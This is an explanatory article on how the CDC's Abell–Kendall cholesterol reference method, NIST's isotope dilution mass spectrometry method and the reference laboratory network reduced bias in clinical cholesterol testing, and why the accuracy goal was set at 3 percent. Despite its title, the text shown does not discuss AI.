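# How the CDC's cholesterol reference method and laboratory network reduced measurement bias, and what this suggests for AI evaluators

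## What does it mean for a cholesterol result to be wrong?

The cholesterol reference method of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is a slow chemical procedure for measuring cholesterol in blood. CDC has used it as a standard since the 1950s. Hospitals and clinics use fast automated instruments from many manufacturers, which do not always agree with one another. CDC and a small network of partner laboratories, which it founded in 1989, compare these instruments with the reference method so that results from different clinics are comparable.

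Cholesterol is a fat-like substance that the body needs for cell membranes, bile acids and some hormones. A person on a standard American diet makes about two thirds of their cholesterol and eats the rest, according to *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO). Blood carries cholesterol inside particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) holds 60 to 70 percent of it and contributes most to the plaque that narrows arteries. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) holds another 20 to 30 percent. "Total serum cholesterol" is the amount in all the particles together, measured in serum, the clear liquid that remains after blood has clotted. American laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while most other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L); 200 mg/dL equals 5.17 mmol/L. At the time of the GAO report, the average American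 adult had about 205 mg/dL.

High cholesterol is associated with more heart disease, and in 1985 the National Institutes of Health launched the National Cholesterol Education Program to persuade Americans to have their cholesterol measured and to advise doctors on whom to treat. The campaign's slogan was "know your cholesterol number", and according to GAO, nearly two thirds of adults had been tested within the previous five years. Those results needed to be accurate, and three organizations offered ways to check them. CDC had its reference method. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement standards agency, had an even more accurate procedure and sold materials of known cholesterol content. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional society, sent the same test samples to thousands of subscribing laboratories so they could compare their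 results.

### How an instrument arrives at a number

Almost all clinical laboratories measure total cholesterol with enzymes, according to *Lipid and Lipoprotein Testing in Resource-Limited Laboratories* (Myers, 2003). The instrument mixes a little serum with a reagent. Enzymes in the reagent react with the cholesterol to produce hydrogen peroxide, which turns a colourless chemical into a dye. More cholesterol gives a deeper colour. The instrument shines light through the mixture and records how much the dye absorbs.

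That gives an amount of colour, and a doctor wants milligrams. The calibrator does the conversion. It is a material with a cholesterol value printed on its label, and the laboratory runs it through the instrument just as it would a patient's sample. Suppose the label gives 200 mg/dL. The instrument measures the calibrator's colour and from then on equates that much colour with 200. A patient whose serum turns out 1.1 times as deep in colour gets a result of 220. (Real instruments may use several calibrators and correct for the colour of the serum itself, but the proportion is the heart of it.)

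So every patient's result depends on the calibrator's label. If the manufacturer labels a calibrator 220 when its true value is 200, the instrument will report 220 for each patient whose true value is 200, and 264 for each patient whose true value is 240. Nothing on the display will look odd. A hospital laboratory administrator told GAO that his newer analysers were "black boxes", easier to use than the old machines but so complex that it was hard to tell when something inside had gone wrong.

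The label is only one possible source of error. The enzymes can also deteriorate or vary over time, and chemists find them hard to characterise. The instrument, reagent and calibrator therefore have to be treated as a single system, the laboratory's "routine method", and a laboratory that combines parts from different companies may have a system that no other laboratory uses. CDC's *Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network Clinical Laboratory Certification Protocol* (2004) puts the main responsibility for the accuracy of such a system on the laboratory that assembled it. Even without such combinations, CDC's list of devices for total cholesterol had 166 entries from 45 manufacturers in April 1994.

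### Bias, imprecision and total error

GAO's report uses a simple example to distinguish two ways a laboratory can go wrong, by being inconsistent or by being inaccurate. An analyser tests a sample with a true value of 200 mg/dL ten times and gives 220 every time. The results are perfectly consistent, but all are 10 percent too high.

The 10 percent is **bias**, the average difference between a method's results and the true value, usually given as a percentage. The consistency is precision. Chemists measure **imprecision** by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated results divided by their mean. The CV in the example is zero. A second analyser might give 190, 212, 197, 205 and so on, averaging 200. It has no bias but considerable imprecision.

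Real instruments have both bias and random variation, and both affect the single result a patient usually gets. **Total error** is the largest combined error to expect in a single result, by convention the limit that 95 out of 100 results fall within. If GAO's analyser had a modest CV of 2 percent on top of its bias, its readings would scatter around 220 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 4.4 mg/dL, and about 95 in 100 would fall between 211 and 229. A patient should therefore expect a result at most about 14 percent above the truth, and most of that error is bias.

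Repeating a test reduces imprecision but not bias. Because single results were unreliable, the National Cholesterol Education Program's panels advised doctors to average measurements from two occasions, and to add a third test if the first two differed by 30 mg/dL or more. Averaging reduces the effect of random laboratory error and of day-to-day changes in the patient's total cholesterol, which average about 6 percent in the synthesis of studies that GAO cites. GAO estimated that laboratory error and these changes together could give someone with a true level of 240 a single result anywhere from 201 to 279. But if the biased analyser reads 220 every time, the average is still 220, however many times the test is repeated.

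A laboratory cannot find its own bias by examining only its own results, so it needs an outside value to compare them with. Nobody can look up how much cholesterol a tube of serum contains, so somebody has to measure it by a better method, and that answer becomes the **reference value**. A result has **traceability** when a documented series of comparisons connects it to such a reference, with the error known at each step. CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Measurements Traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol*, a 1994 notice to the country's laboratories, treats precision and accuracy separately. A laboratory can achieve precision by itself through internal quality control, but to achieve accuracy it has to improve its calibration and verify the link to the reference.

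### Why bias does more harm here than in many other tests

For many blood tests, a laboratory's bias does little harm because it affects both the patient's result and the normal range used to judge it. The laboratory gets that range by testing healthy people on its own instrument. If healthy people truly range from 30 to 100 units of something and the instrument reads 10 percent high, the laboratory will find a normal range of 33 to 110. A patient whose true level is 105 will get a result of 115.5, which is above 110, so the doctor will correctly conclude that the level is high.

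A conventional normal range covers the middle 95 percent of healthy people. It is a poor guide for cholesterol, because in the United States a normal level was often an unhealthy one. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, an American heart study, screened some 361,000 men, and a tenth of them had about 263 mg/dL or more. GAO reports that these men were four times as likely to die from heart disease as the men in the lowest fifth, who were below 182. The upper limit of a normal range for the men screened would have been above 263, so many of the men at fourfold risk would have counted as normal. *Management of elevated serum cholesterol* (1988), a study of how family doctors treated patients in their thirties, warned that the "normal ranges" on laboratory result sheets could mislead.

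The education program's experts therefore dropped the comparison with one's neighbours and drew fixed lines. The *Report of the National Cholesterol Education Program Expert Panel* (1988) sorted all adults, whatever their age, into these classes:

| Total cholesterol | Class | What the panel advised |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 mg/dL | Desirable | Test again within five years |
| 200 to 239 mg/dL | Borderline high | Dietary advice and a yearly check; full lipoprotein analysis for people with heart disease or two other risk factors |
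| 240 mg/dL and above | High | Full lipoprotein analysis, then treatment according to LDL |

Risk rises steadily with cholesterol, with no jump at 200 or 240. Goodman conceded in *The National Cholesterol Education Program*, an account of the panel's work, that the panel had set these two levels "somewhat arbitrarily" using a very large body of population data. That is a reasonable way to make a guideline, but it matters to laboratories because the cutoffs have meaning only on the scale used to plot the risk curve. They differ in this way from a melting point, which is the same physical event even if the thermometer is badly marked.

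The decision points for cholesterol are defined on CDC's scale. CDC's 2004 protocol traces them to national population studies whose cholesterol assays CDC had standardised to its reference method, the Abell–Kendall method, a manual chemical procedure. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011) describes how CDC's Lipid Standardization Program used frozen pools of serum with known values to hold research laboratories to one standard over decades. CDC's protocol also bases every comparison on serum from a vein, for the stated reason that the population studies had used it, and a laboratory that wants to certify a finger-prick device has to collect venous serum from the same patients as well.

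A cholesterol result is wrong to the extent that it differs from what CDC's method would have given, because 240 was found to be worth a doctor's attention when measured by that method. A laboratory could therefore, in principle, come closer than CDC to the true chemical value and still sort its patients badly. In practice, matching CDC and measuring the true value are nearly the same aim, since the reference method is itself close to the best available measurement, but the guidelines depend on matching CDC.

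If a doctor applies the national cutoffs to results from the biased analyser, which reads 10 percent high, everyone whose true level is between 219 and 239 mg/dL gets a result of 240 or more and moves from "borderline high" to "high". Everyone between 182 and 199 loses the "desirable" label. An analyser that reads 10 percent low would classify people with true levels from 240 to 266 as only borderline high. Bias shifts all of a laboratory's patients in the same direction, whereas imprecision shifts some up and others down. Because American adults averaged 205 mg/dL, a great many were close enough to a cutoff for bias to put them in the wrong category. Errors near the cutoffs matter most, since a patient at 350 needs attention even if the result is 10 percent off.

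Some analysers did produce errors of about 10 percent. GAO summarises a 1990 comparison in which Kaufman and colleagues tested desk-top analysers, the small machines used in doctors' offices and at health fairs, under tightly controlled conditions. DuPont's Analyst was about 10 percent high at both 200 and 240 mg/dL, while Abbott's Vision was within 1.3 percent. A person with a true level of 220 would have got a result of about 242 from the Analyst and about 222 from the Vision, and so received different advice. For some patients that advice would eventually have included drugs, which GAO notes may be a lifelong commitment. Large hospital laboratories did better, and the spread among laboratories fell from about 24 percent in 1949 to about 6 percent in the 1980s.

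Doctors still act on fixed cholesterol thresholds, though the thresholds have changed since 1988. LDL was the basis for treatment even in the first guideline, and it is now the main focus. The National Lipid Association's *2026 ACC/AHA/Multisociety Dyslipidemia Guideline Released* (2026) reports that the American guideline of March 2026 replaced the 2018 version and brought back treatment goals for LDL. Pharmacy Times' *Earlier Intervention, Lower Cholesterol* (2026) lists the goals as below 100, 70 or 55 mg/dL, depending on the patient's risk. At 55 mg/dL, a 10 percent bias is 5 or 6 mg/dL, enough to put a patient on the wrong side of the goal. The ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, notes in a guidance document that some laboratories print normal ranges for lipids on their reports while others print the guidelines' thresholds.

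### From the best measurement to the patient's result

The most accurate method of measuring cholesterol is impractical to run on every patient, so the US National Reference System for Cholesterol links routine tests to it through a chain of comparisons, without requiring all laboratories to buy the same instrument. The system grew out of work that a laboratory standards committee began in 1977. At the top of the chain is NIST's definitive method, isotope dilution mass spectrometry, which needs special equipment and costly materials. NIST uses it to assign values to reference materials. CDC's reference method comes next and is cheaper, but it is still too laborious for a hospital. CDC and its partner laboratories run it on samples that manufacturers and clinical laboratories have also measured, and the manufacturers use the comparison to correct the values they assign to their calibrators.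 Clinics use these calibrators to set the instruments that measure patients' serum, so an error at any step affects every result that depends on it.

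## How does the Abell–Kendall method work, and how close is it to the truth?

In this chain, CDC uses a procedure that Abell, Levy, Brodie and Kendall published in the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* in 1952. They presented it as a simplified way to measure total cholesterol in serum and claimed to have shown that it was specific, meaning that it responds only to cholesterol. The claim was nearly right, since about 98 percent of what the procedure measures is cholesterol.

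Duncan, Cooper and colleagues at CDC later documented the modified version that the agency uses as its reference. They kept the chemistry. According to *Review of methods for the determination of cellular cholesterol content* (Zhou, Zong and Xu, 2025), the main change was replacing petroleum ether with hexane, a safer solvent.

### From serum to a green solution

The Abell–Kendall method prepares serum for the Liebermann–Burchard reaction, a colour reaction known since 1885. In this reaction, cholesterol turns green in a mixture of acetic anhydride, water-free acetic acid and concentrated sulfuric acid, and more cholesterol gives a deeper green. Adding this mixture directly to serum would give an unreliable colour, because serum also contains proteins, pigments and fats, and because its cholesterol comes in two forms.

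Most of the cholesterol in blood is esterified, meaning that each molecule carries a fatty acid, and the rest is free. Esters and free cholesterol give different depths of green, so the colour would depend partly on the mix. The chemist therefore first treats the serum with potassium hydroxide dissolved in alcohol, which splits off the fatty acids in a step called saponification. Afterwards all the cholesterol is free, like the pure cholesterol used as the standard, unless the reaction stops early and leaves some esters behind.

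Next the chemist shakes the mixture with hexane, an oily solvent that does not mix with the watery layer. Cholesterol moves into the hexane, while proteins, salts and most of the pigments stay behind. Herrmann, at the Lilly Research Laboratories, found that a quicker method, which applied a different colour reagent (ferric chloride) directly to serum, gave results that were too high. When he used Abell's extraction before the same colour reaction, the falsely high values disappeared. But extraction does not separate cholesterol from the other sterols, a family of molecules that share its four-ring skeleton, because they dissolve in hexane too.

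The chemist then evaporates a measured portion of the hexane to leave a dry residue. The residue must be dry because acetic anhydride reacts with water. Hexane evaporates quickly, so an extract left open too long before the portion is measured becomes more concentrated and gives a high result.

Finally, the chemist adds the colour reagent to the dry residue, waits for the green to develop, and measures how much orange light, at 620 nanometres, the solution absorbs. The reaction is sensitive to its conditions, and Boerma (1979), a Dutch doctoral thesis, treated light, wavelength and temperature as sources of interference. The chemist therefore runs standards of known cholesterol content in the same batch, so that a warm room changes the green in every tube alike.

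CDC's *Reference Methods*, a description of the agency's lipid procedures, names the standard as SRM 911c, a nearly pure cholesterol that NIST certifies and sells. The main difference in kind between the reference method and a hospital analyser is that the reference method is calibrated with a weighed amount of this substance, while the analyser relies on the value a manufacturer printed on a calibrator.

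### One sample from absorbance to mg/dL

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chemist extracts 0.5 mL of a patient's serum into 10 mL of hexane and evaporates 4 mL of the extract in a tube. The dry tube then holds four tenths of the cholesterol in the original serum. Three more tubes hold known amounts of pure cholesterol, and a blank contains only the reagent.

A photometer shines light of intensity *I₀* into each tube and records the intensity *I* that comes out. The absorbance is

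$$A = \log_{10}(I_0/I)$$

Chemists use this logarithm because, unlike the fraction of light that gets through, it rises in direct proportion to the amount of coloured substance.

| Tube | Absorbance | Absorbance minus blank |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.2 mg pure cholesterol | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 0.4 mg pure cholesterol | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| 0.6 mg pure cholesterol | 0.730 | 0.720 |
| Patient's serum | 0.514 | 0.504 |

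The standards show that each milligram of cholesterol adds 1.2 to the absorbance, so the patient's tube contains 0.504 / 1.2 = 0.42 mg. That is four tenths of the total, so the 0.5 mL of serum held 0.42 × 10/4 = 1.05 mg, which is 2.1 mg per millilitre, or 210 mg/dL.

An error in any factor of this calculation changes the result in proportion. If the pipette delivers 0.495 mL of serum instead of 0.5 mL, the result is one percent low, at about 208. If the "pure" cholesterol contains one percent of a colourless impurity, the chemist overestimates the cholesterol in every standard, and the patient's result is one percent high, at about 212. If the hexane leaves one percent of the cholesterol behind, the result is again one percent low, unless the standards also went through the extraction and lost the same share.

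Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors of this kind. When CDC assigns a value to one of its own serum pools, it analyses the pool in 12 separate runs of four samples each, for 48 measurements in all. It puts the method's overall CV at 1 percent or less. If the 48 measurements were independent and each scattered by 1 percent, their average would scatter by only about 0.14 percent. If all the scatter came from differences between runs, there would in effect be only 12 independent results, and the average would scatter by about 0.29 percent. Both figures are far smaller than the errors of an office analyser. But averaging does not remove a bias in the chemistry, because all 48 measurements share it, and finding such a bias requires a method that uses different chemistry.

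### The definitive method

In the National Reference System for Cholesterol, NIST's definitive method supplies that different chemistry. *A Reference Method Laboratory Network for Cholesterol* (Myers, Kimberly and colleagues, 2000) explains that the system also includes NIST's certified pure cholesterol, which CDC uses to calibrate its method. The two agencies also compare their methods directly from time to time. Calibration can show that the green produced by a milligram of pure cholesterol has the right value, but not whether something else in the serum is also turning green.

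Cohen, Hertz and colleagues (1980), in *Total serum cholesterol by isotope dilution/mass spectrometry*, developed the definitive method for a study group of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry that needed to establish how accurate a candidate reference method was. The definitive method does not rely on a colour reaction.

The chemist adds a known weight of "labelled" cholesterol to the serum. Heavier isotopes have replaced some of its atoms, so it weighs slightly more than ordinary cholesterol but behaves almost exactly like it. Cohen and colleagues used a version with seven atoms of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. After the labelled and ordinary cholesterol have mixed, the chemist releases cholesterol from its esters, extracts it and converts it into a form that vaporises easily. The vapour passes through a gas chromatograph, a thin tube in which different substances travel at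 different speeds. In the NIST procedure of the late 1990s, the tube was 30 metres long and cholesterol emerged after about 6.3 minutes. A mass spectrometer then sorts ions by mass and compares the signals at mass 458 for ordinary cholesterol and 461 for labelled.

For the same illustrative serum, the chemist adds exactly 1 mg of labelled cholesterol to 0.5 mL and finds that the signal from the ordinary cholesterol is 1.034 times as strong as the signal from the labelled cholesterol. The 0.5 mL of serum therefore held 1.034 mg of cholesterol, or about 207 mg/dL. If a careless extraction loses a third of the material, it loses a third of both kinds of cholesterol, so the ratio is still 1.034. This is the main advantage over the colour method, where any loss that the standards do not share lowers the result.

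The ratio is reliable only if the labelled cholesterol and the patient's own mix completely before any is lost. The labelled cholesterol is added in free form, while most of the patient's is esterified, so saponification has to be thorough here too. The label itself can also cause problems. Ellerbe, Phinney and colleagues (1999), in *Validation of New Instrumentation for Isotope Dilution Mass Spectrometric Determination of Organic Serum Analytes*, point out that deuterium is generally the only stable label that noticeably changes how organic compounds behave. *Isotope dilution/mass spectrometry of serum cholesterol*, which proposed another definitive method, used carbon-13 as the label.

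Another substance could distort the result if it had the same mass as cholesterol and emerged from the chromatograph column at the same time. Ellerbe, Phinney and colleagues describe how NIST checks for such substances without having to know what they are. The chemists measure a representative subset of samples again, using different ions, a different column or a different way of ionising the molecules. To go undetected, an interfering substance would have to emerge together with cholesterol on each column and produce the same ions in the same proportions each time, which Ellerbe and colleagues consider highly unlikely.

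By 1997, the spectrometer NIST used for these measurements was nearly 20 years old, and spare parts were running out. Before relying on the replacement, the chemists used it to remeasure stored cholesterol samples from four serum materials. The old and new machines agreed to within 0.2 percent, and the CVs on each were below 0.5 percent.

Even so, the method at the top of the hierarchy depends on a pure cholesterol standard. *Comparison of two isotope dilution/mass spectrometric methods for determination of total serum cholesterol* describes a systematic difference of a few percent between the method of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) and one developed separately at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. That is larger than the error anyone hoped to find in the Abell–Kendall method. The difference came from the Swedish laboratory's cholesterol standard, which contained lathosterol,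 a related sterol. When the laboratory switched to the American reference cholesterol, the average difference fell to 0.2 percent.

That is good evidence that the two methods work. It also means their close agreement depends on one shared material. CDC calibrates its procedures to NIST materials too, so a mistake in NIST's purity figure would shift everybody's results together, and comparing them would not reveal it.

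### Why the reference method reads high

With a trustworthy definitive method in hand, NIST and CDC could ask how far off the colour method was. Ellerbe and other colleagues reported the answer in *A Comparison of Results for Cholesterol in Human Serum* (1990). On solutions of pure cholesterol the two methods agreed. On human serum the reference method read 1.6 percent higher on average, whether the serum was fresh, frozen or freeze-dried. (Myers and colleagues give the difference as 1.5 percent.)

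The agreement on pure solutions rules out misread standards and a faulty photometer, since either would have made those results wrong too. Freezing or drying can't explain the gap, because fresh serum showed the same one. Something naturally in serum had to be adding to the green, but in 1990 the chemists could say only that there was an undetected interference.

Bernert and colleagues investigated the difference the next year in *Factors influencing the accuracy of the national reference system total cholesterol reference method* (1991). They tested possible causes using SRM 909, a well-studied NIST serum. More than half of the difference came from cholesterol's precursors, which the body makes on the way to cholesterol, and phytosterols, the plant equivalents of cholesterol, which people absorb in small amounts from food. CDC's method measures both along with cholesterol. Up to another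 20 percent may come from forms of 7-hydroxycholesterol, which arise when cholesterol oxidises and also react with the Liebermann–Burchard reagent. Most of these appeared to be in the serum already rather than produced by the hot alkali. Impurities in the standard and leftover esters contributed very little.

In the illustrative serum, which measures 210 by colour and 207 by mass spectrometry, the other sterols would therefore account for about 2 of the 3 extra milligrams. The rest of the gap is unexplained, but it would be well under 1 percent of the result.

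CDC probably could not reduce the problem much by choosing a better wavelength. *Reactivity of key metabolic sterols in standard colorimetric assays for cholesterol* (1982) compared the colours that different sterols give. Lanosterol, an early precursor, absorbs most strongly at 450 nanometres with the Liebermann–Burchard reagent, far from the 620 that CDC uses. But desmosterol, a later precursor, gives a colour that differs from cholesterol's in strength and has nearly the same spectrum, so light alone cannot separate the two. A gas chromatograph can, because the molecules come out at different times. The enzymes in routine analysers are not a perfect alternative either. Zhou and colleagues note that one of them, cholesterol oxidase, may also react with other sterols.

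### Why CDC kept the higher scale

CDC has known since at least 1990 that its reference method gives results about 1.6 percent too high. It could have divided every result by 1.016 but chose not to, mainly because the medical cutoffs come from studies that used CDC's scale and so include the same error.

Miida (2024), in *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing*, writes that chemists had already published mass spectrometry methods for cholesterol when CDC set up its network. But the Framingham Study, which established total cholesterol as a risk factor for heart disease in 1957, had used the Abell–Kendall method, as had a large drug trial, the Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial. Staying with the method kept new results comparable with the evidence from these studies.

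A cutoff of 240 mg/dL on CDC's scale is about 236 on NIST's, and 200 becomes about 197. If laboratories had moved to NIST's scale while the guideline's cutoffs stayed the same, a person at 242 would have dropped to 238 and left the "high" class with no change in their blood. The experts could have moved the cutoffs too, but then doctors would have had to learn 197 and 236, and every older study would have needed a note about the change of scale. That is a lot of disruption for a correction of less than 4 mg/dL at 240.

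The argument works only if the error is consistent from person to person. An error of 1.6 percent in everyone is harmless because it is equivalent to using a slightly different unit of measurement. If the error were zero in one person and 5 percent in the next, it would misclassify people at random, and no correction factor would help. Bernert and colleagues found the bias both small and consistent among samples, so they judged that the method still met the requirements for a reference. Ellerbe and colleagues had reached a similar view in 1990, calling the difference clinically insignificant "at present".

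The size of the error depends on how much of the other sterols a person's blood contains. Someone with an unusually high level of plant sterols would get an error larger than 1.6 percent, and subtracting the average error would not correct it. This is a problem when measuring such a patient, but it matters much less for CDC's main use of the method, which is to check the calibration of instruments on many people's serum.

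### Two reference methods at CDC

The stronger pressure for change has come from the difficulty of the work. The Abell–Kendall method is slow, depends heavily on the analyst's skill, and requires concentrated sulfuric acid. Miida, whose country's reference work is tied to CDC's network, fears that there will soon be no successors able to do it. A national system is fragile if only a few experienced chemists can reproduce its reference, however good their results are.

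CDC has built a replacement that applies the same principle as NIST's method. Edwards, Kimberly and colleagues described it in *Proposed serum cholesterol reference measurement procedure by gas chromatography-isotope dilution mass spectrometry* (2011). They tested it on 17 serum pools, 10 samples that had not been pooled or processed, and two NIST serum materials. Its results differed from NIST's values by 0.5 percent on average, and its total CVs on the two NIST materials were 0.61 and 0.73 percent. They also added a mixture of seven other sterols to serum and found that none interfered.

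Against the Abell–Kendall method, the average difference was again 1.6 percent. That number is worth more than it looks. It comes from a different mass spectrometry procedure, in a different agency, some twenty years after the NIST comparison, and it means that CDC's colour method had barely moved relative to the truth in the meantime. (Miida puts the gap at approximately 2 percent, which seems to be a rounding.)

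The Abell–Kendall method is still in use. On the current page for its heart disease laboratory, *CVD Reference Laboratory*, CDC lists both procedures for total cholesterol and says that it maintains mass spectrometry to meet increasing demand. An outside accreditation body approved the laboratory as a calibration laboratory in February 2024. A certificate that CDC (2026) gave to one of its network laboratories still lists total cholesterol "by Abell-Kendall"; the research company Medpace posted it in April 2026. The programmes for LDL and HDL cholesterol have not fully switched to mass spectrometry either. According to Miida, nobody has enough data on how much the two methods differ for those fractions, and any change would also need the agreement of epidemiologists and clinicians.

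A manufacturer can now have a total cholesterol test checked against either reference. CDC's *Total Cholesterol (TC) Certification Protocol Using TC-IDMS RMP* (2022) covers checks against the isotope dilution mass spectrometry reference measurement procedure (IDMS RMP). It allows an average bias of up to 3.3 percent from the mass spectrometry result and has no step for converting between the two scales.

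The choice of reference can decide whether an instrument passes. An instrument that reads 2 percent above the Abell–Kendall method reads about 3.6 percent above mass spectrometry, so it would meet a 3.3 percent limit against the Abell–Kendall method but fail it against mass spectrometry. An instrument that reads 4 percent below the Abell–Kendall method is only about 2.5 percent below mass spectrometry, so it would fail against the first and pass against the second. Chemists in 1990 could reasonably call the difference between the two methods clinically insignificant, but it is about half of the error that CDC allows a manufacturer.

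## Why was the accuracy goal set at three percent?

While one panel of the National Cholesterol Education Program was setting the 200 and 240 mg/dL cutoffs, the program's Laboratory Standardization Panel was examining whether American laboratories measured cholesterol well enough for doctors to use those cutoffs. The laboratory panel's first report, *Current status of blood cholesterol measurement in clinical laboratories* (1988), came out in the same month as the cutoffs and, according to Myers and colleagues, concluded that the quality of testing was inadequate. A longer report, *Recommendations for improving cholesterol measurement*, followed in 1990.

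The panel set interim limits of 5 percent for each laboratory's bias and 5 percent for its imprecision, measured as the coefficient of variation. Both limits were to fall to 3 percent by 1992. The panel also asked all laboratories to adopt the same cutoffs and to make their results traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol. Myers and colleagues point out that laboratories had never before had specific criteria for judging whether their cholesterol results were reliable.

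The panel had no power to enforce these recommendations. CDC reported in its 1994 notice that the government's national health objectives for the year 2000 called for at least 90 percent of clinical laboratories to meet the accuracy standard. The legal limit was looser. Under a 1988 law on clinical laboratories, the Health Care Financing Administration, the federal agency that inspected them, allowed results on test samples to be up to 10 percent off.

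### Turning two limits into one

The panel combined its two limits into one figure for the total error of a single result:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias} + 1.96 \times \text{CV}$$

If a laboratory's results follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of their own average. With the limits on bias and imprecision both at 3 percent, the limit on total error is 3 + 1.96 × 3 = 8.88 percent, which the panel rounded to 8.9. At a true value of 240 mg/dL, that allows results from 219 to 261.

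The same formula gives 5 + 1.96 × 5 = 14.8 percent for the interim limits, but GAO reports the interim goal as 14.2 percent. That may be a misprint, or the panel may have calculated it slightly differently in 1988. The difference is about 1.4 mg/dL at the 240 cutoff.

The choice of 1.96 is open to argument. It is the right multiplier for a laboratory with no bias, whose results are equally likely to be too high or too low. But a laboratory that reads 3 percent high with a CV of 3 percent almost never gets a result 8.9 percent too low, so only 2.5 percent of its results exceed the limit. For 5 percent to exceed it, the multiplier should be about 1.65. A European proposal of 1992, reproduced in Westgard's *Quality Requirements*, uses 1.65, which with the panel's limits would give a total of just under 8 percent. In a discussion of how to grade its cholesterol survey, the College of American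 Pathologists (CAP 2012) instead doubles the CV, which gives 9 percent.

A more serious problem with a single total is that it lets a laboratory trade one kind of error for the other. A laboratory with no bias and a CV of 4.5 percent has a total error of 8.8 percent. So does one with a CV of 1 percent and a bias of 6.8 percent. Both meet the total goal, but the second reports cholesterol values that are too high for nearly all its patients, and will do so again when they are retested next year. CAP's grading proposal could easily allow this, because it would pass a test system if at least 95 percent of the laboratories using it came within 9 percent of the reference value. Suppose a system reads 5 percent high everywhere, and results from the laboratories using it scatter by 2 percent around that. About 98 percent of the laboratories would be within 9 percent, and the system would pass.

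So a limit on total error can't replace the separate 3 percent limit on bias. In its discussion, CAP also says that bias and imprecision should each be below 3 percent.

### A patient at 233

The effect of the limits is easiest to see in someone just below a cutoff, such as a person with a borderline-high true level of 233 mg/dL. If the laboratory has a CV of exactly 3 percent, its results have a standard deviation of about 7 mg/dL.

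If the laboratory has no bias, its results for this person average 233, and about 16 percent of them will be 240 or more, because 240 is one standard deviation above the average. If the laboratory reads 3 percent high, which the goal just allows, the average becomes 240 and the person has an even chance of being classified as "high." Some systems had a larger bias, including the AM Perspective, which GAO lists as averaging 6.3 percent too high across 18 laboratories. Its results for this person would average 248, and 85 percent of them would be 240 or more.

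These figures leave out the patient's own day-to-day variation, which has an average CV of 6.1 percent in the 1993 synthesis that GAO cites. Some people vary much more. In one small study that GAO describes, researchers measured 20 people weekly for four weeks. Eight moved into or out of a risk category, and two moved between "desirable" and "high". In another, one patient's cholesterol fell from nearly 300 mg/dL to just over 220 within a week. Cholesterol also runs about 2.5 percent higher in winter than in summer, nearly as much as the bias the panel would accept.

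Independent sources of scatter combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A laboratory CV of 3 percent and a personal CV of 6.1 percent therefore make

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 6.1^2} = 6.8 \text{ percent}$$

Variation within the patient accounts for about 80 percent of the variance, even when the laboratory only just meets its goal. Averaging two results, as the education program advised, divides the scatter by the square root of two, reducing it from 6.8 percent to 4.8 percent, but does not change the bias.

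The table gives the chance that our person at 233 gets a result of 240 or more, assuming the same laboratory runs both tests.

| Laboratory's bias | Laboratory scatter only | One test, with the person's own variation | Average of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| None | 16% | 33% | 27% |
| +3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +6.3% | 85% | 68% | 74% |

As the last column shows, a second test at an unbiased laboratory reduces the chance of a wrong classification from 33 to 27 percent. At the laboratory whose results are 6.3 percent too high, a second test increases that chance from 68 to 74 percent. Ordering more tests from that laboratory will only make a doctor more confident in the wrong classification.

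GAO's range of 201 to 279 for a single test at a true level of 240 amounts to a total error of about 16 percent. For an average of two tests, GAO puts the error at about 12 percent, and the formula behind it explains why the figure isn't lower:

$$3 + 1.96 \times \frac{6.8}{\sqrt{2}} = 12.4 \text{ percent}$$

With four tests the total would be 9.7 percent, and with a hundred it would still be over 3.

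Ordinary variation also explains why two careful tests so often disagree. At a true level of 240 mg/dL, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 23 mg/dL. The program advised a third test when two results differed by 30 mg/dL or more, and about one person in five would show such a gap even with nothing wrong in the patient or the laboratory. GAO describes an alternative rule that accepts two results if they differ by no more than 16 percent of their mean. Results of 240 and 200 differ by 18 percent of their mean, so the doctor would order a third test. Under the same assumptions, about one pair in ten would fail this rule by chance.

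### Why three, and not five or one

According to CDC's certification protocol, the panel wanted laboratories to trace their results to the reference system in order to classify patients properly at the cutoffs. That purpose alone doesn't explain why the goal was 3 percent, because any bias misclassifies some patients. Even an upward bias of 1 percent moves people with cholesterol between 238 and 240 into the "high" class.

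A larger bias misclassifies more people. Suppose adults' true levels form a bell curve around 205 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 40. (The real distribution is less tidy, and 40 is a round figure.) If every laboratory read 5 percent high, about 9 percent of all adults would wrongly cross the 240 line. If every laboratory read 3 percent high, about 5 percent would, and at 1 percent high, fewer than 2 percent would. The number falls steadily as the bias shrinks, but even a small bias misclassifies some people. In practice some laboratories read high and others low, so the national total of "high" patients may come out about right, but that doesn't help the people whose own laboratory is off.

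Someone therefore had to decide how much misclassification to accept, and the laboratories' performance at the time probably weighed heavily in that decision. The panel's first report, whose figures GAO reproduces, showed that the spread among laboratories had long been falling but had levelled off, at 6.4 percent in 1983 and 6.2 percent in 1986. CAP also tracked the scatter within individual laboratories, which fell from 4.1 percent in 1975 to 3.5 percent in 1985.

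Taken together, these numbers allow a rough estimate of how biased the laboratories were. If the spread among laboratories was 6.2 percent and ordinary scatter inside each one accounted for 3.5, the rest must come from laboratories having different averages:

$$\sqrt{6.2^2 - 3.5^2} = 5.1 \text{ percent}$$

If the biases formed a bell curve around zero with that standard deviation, about two thirds of laboratories were within 5 percent of the reference and fewer than half were within 3. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because CAP's processed samples caused errors of their own, but it helps explain why the limits were tightened in two steps. Most of the surveyed laboratories could already meet the interim limits. To meet the 1992 limits, a typical laboratory had to reduce its scatter slightly, from 3.5 to 3 percent, and improve its calibration considerably.

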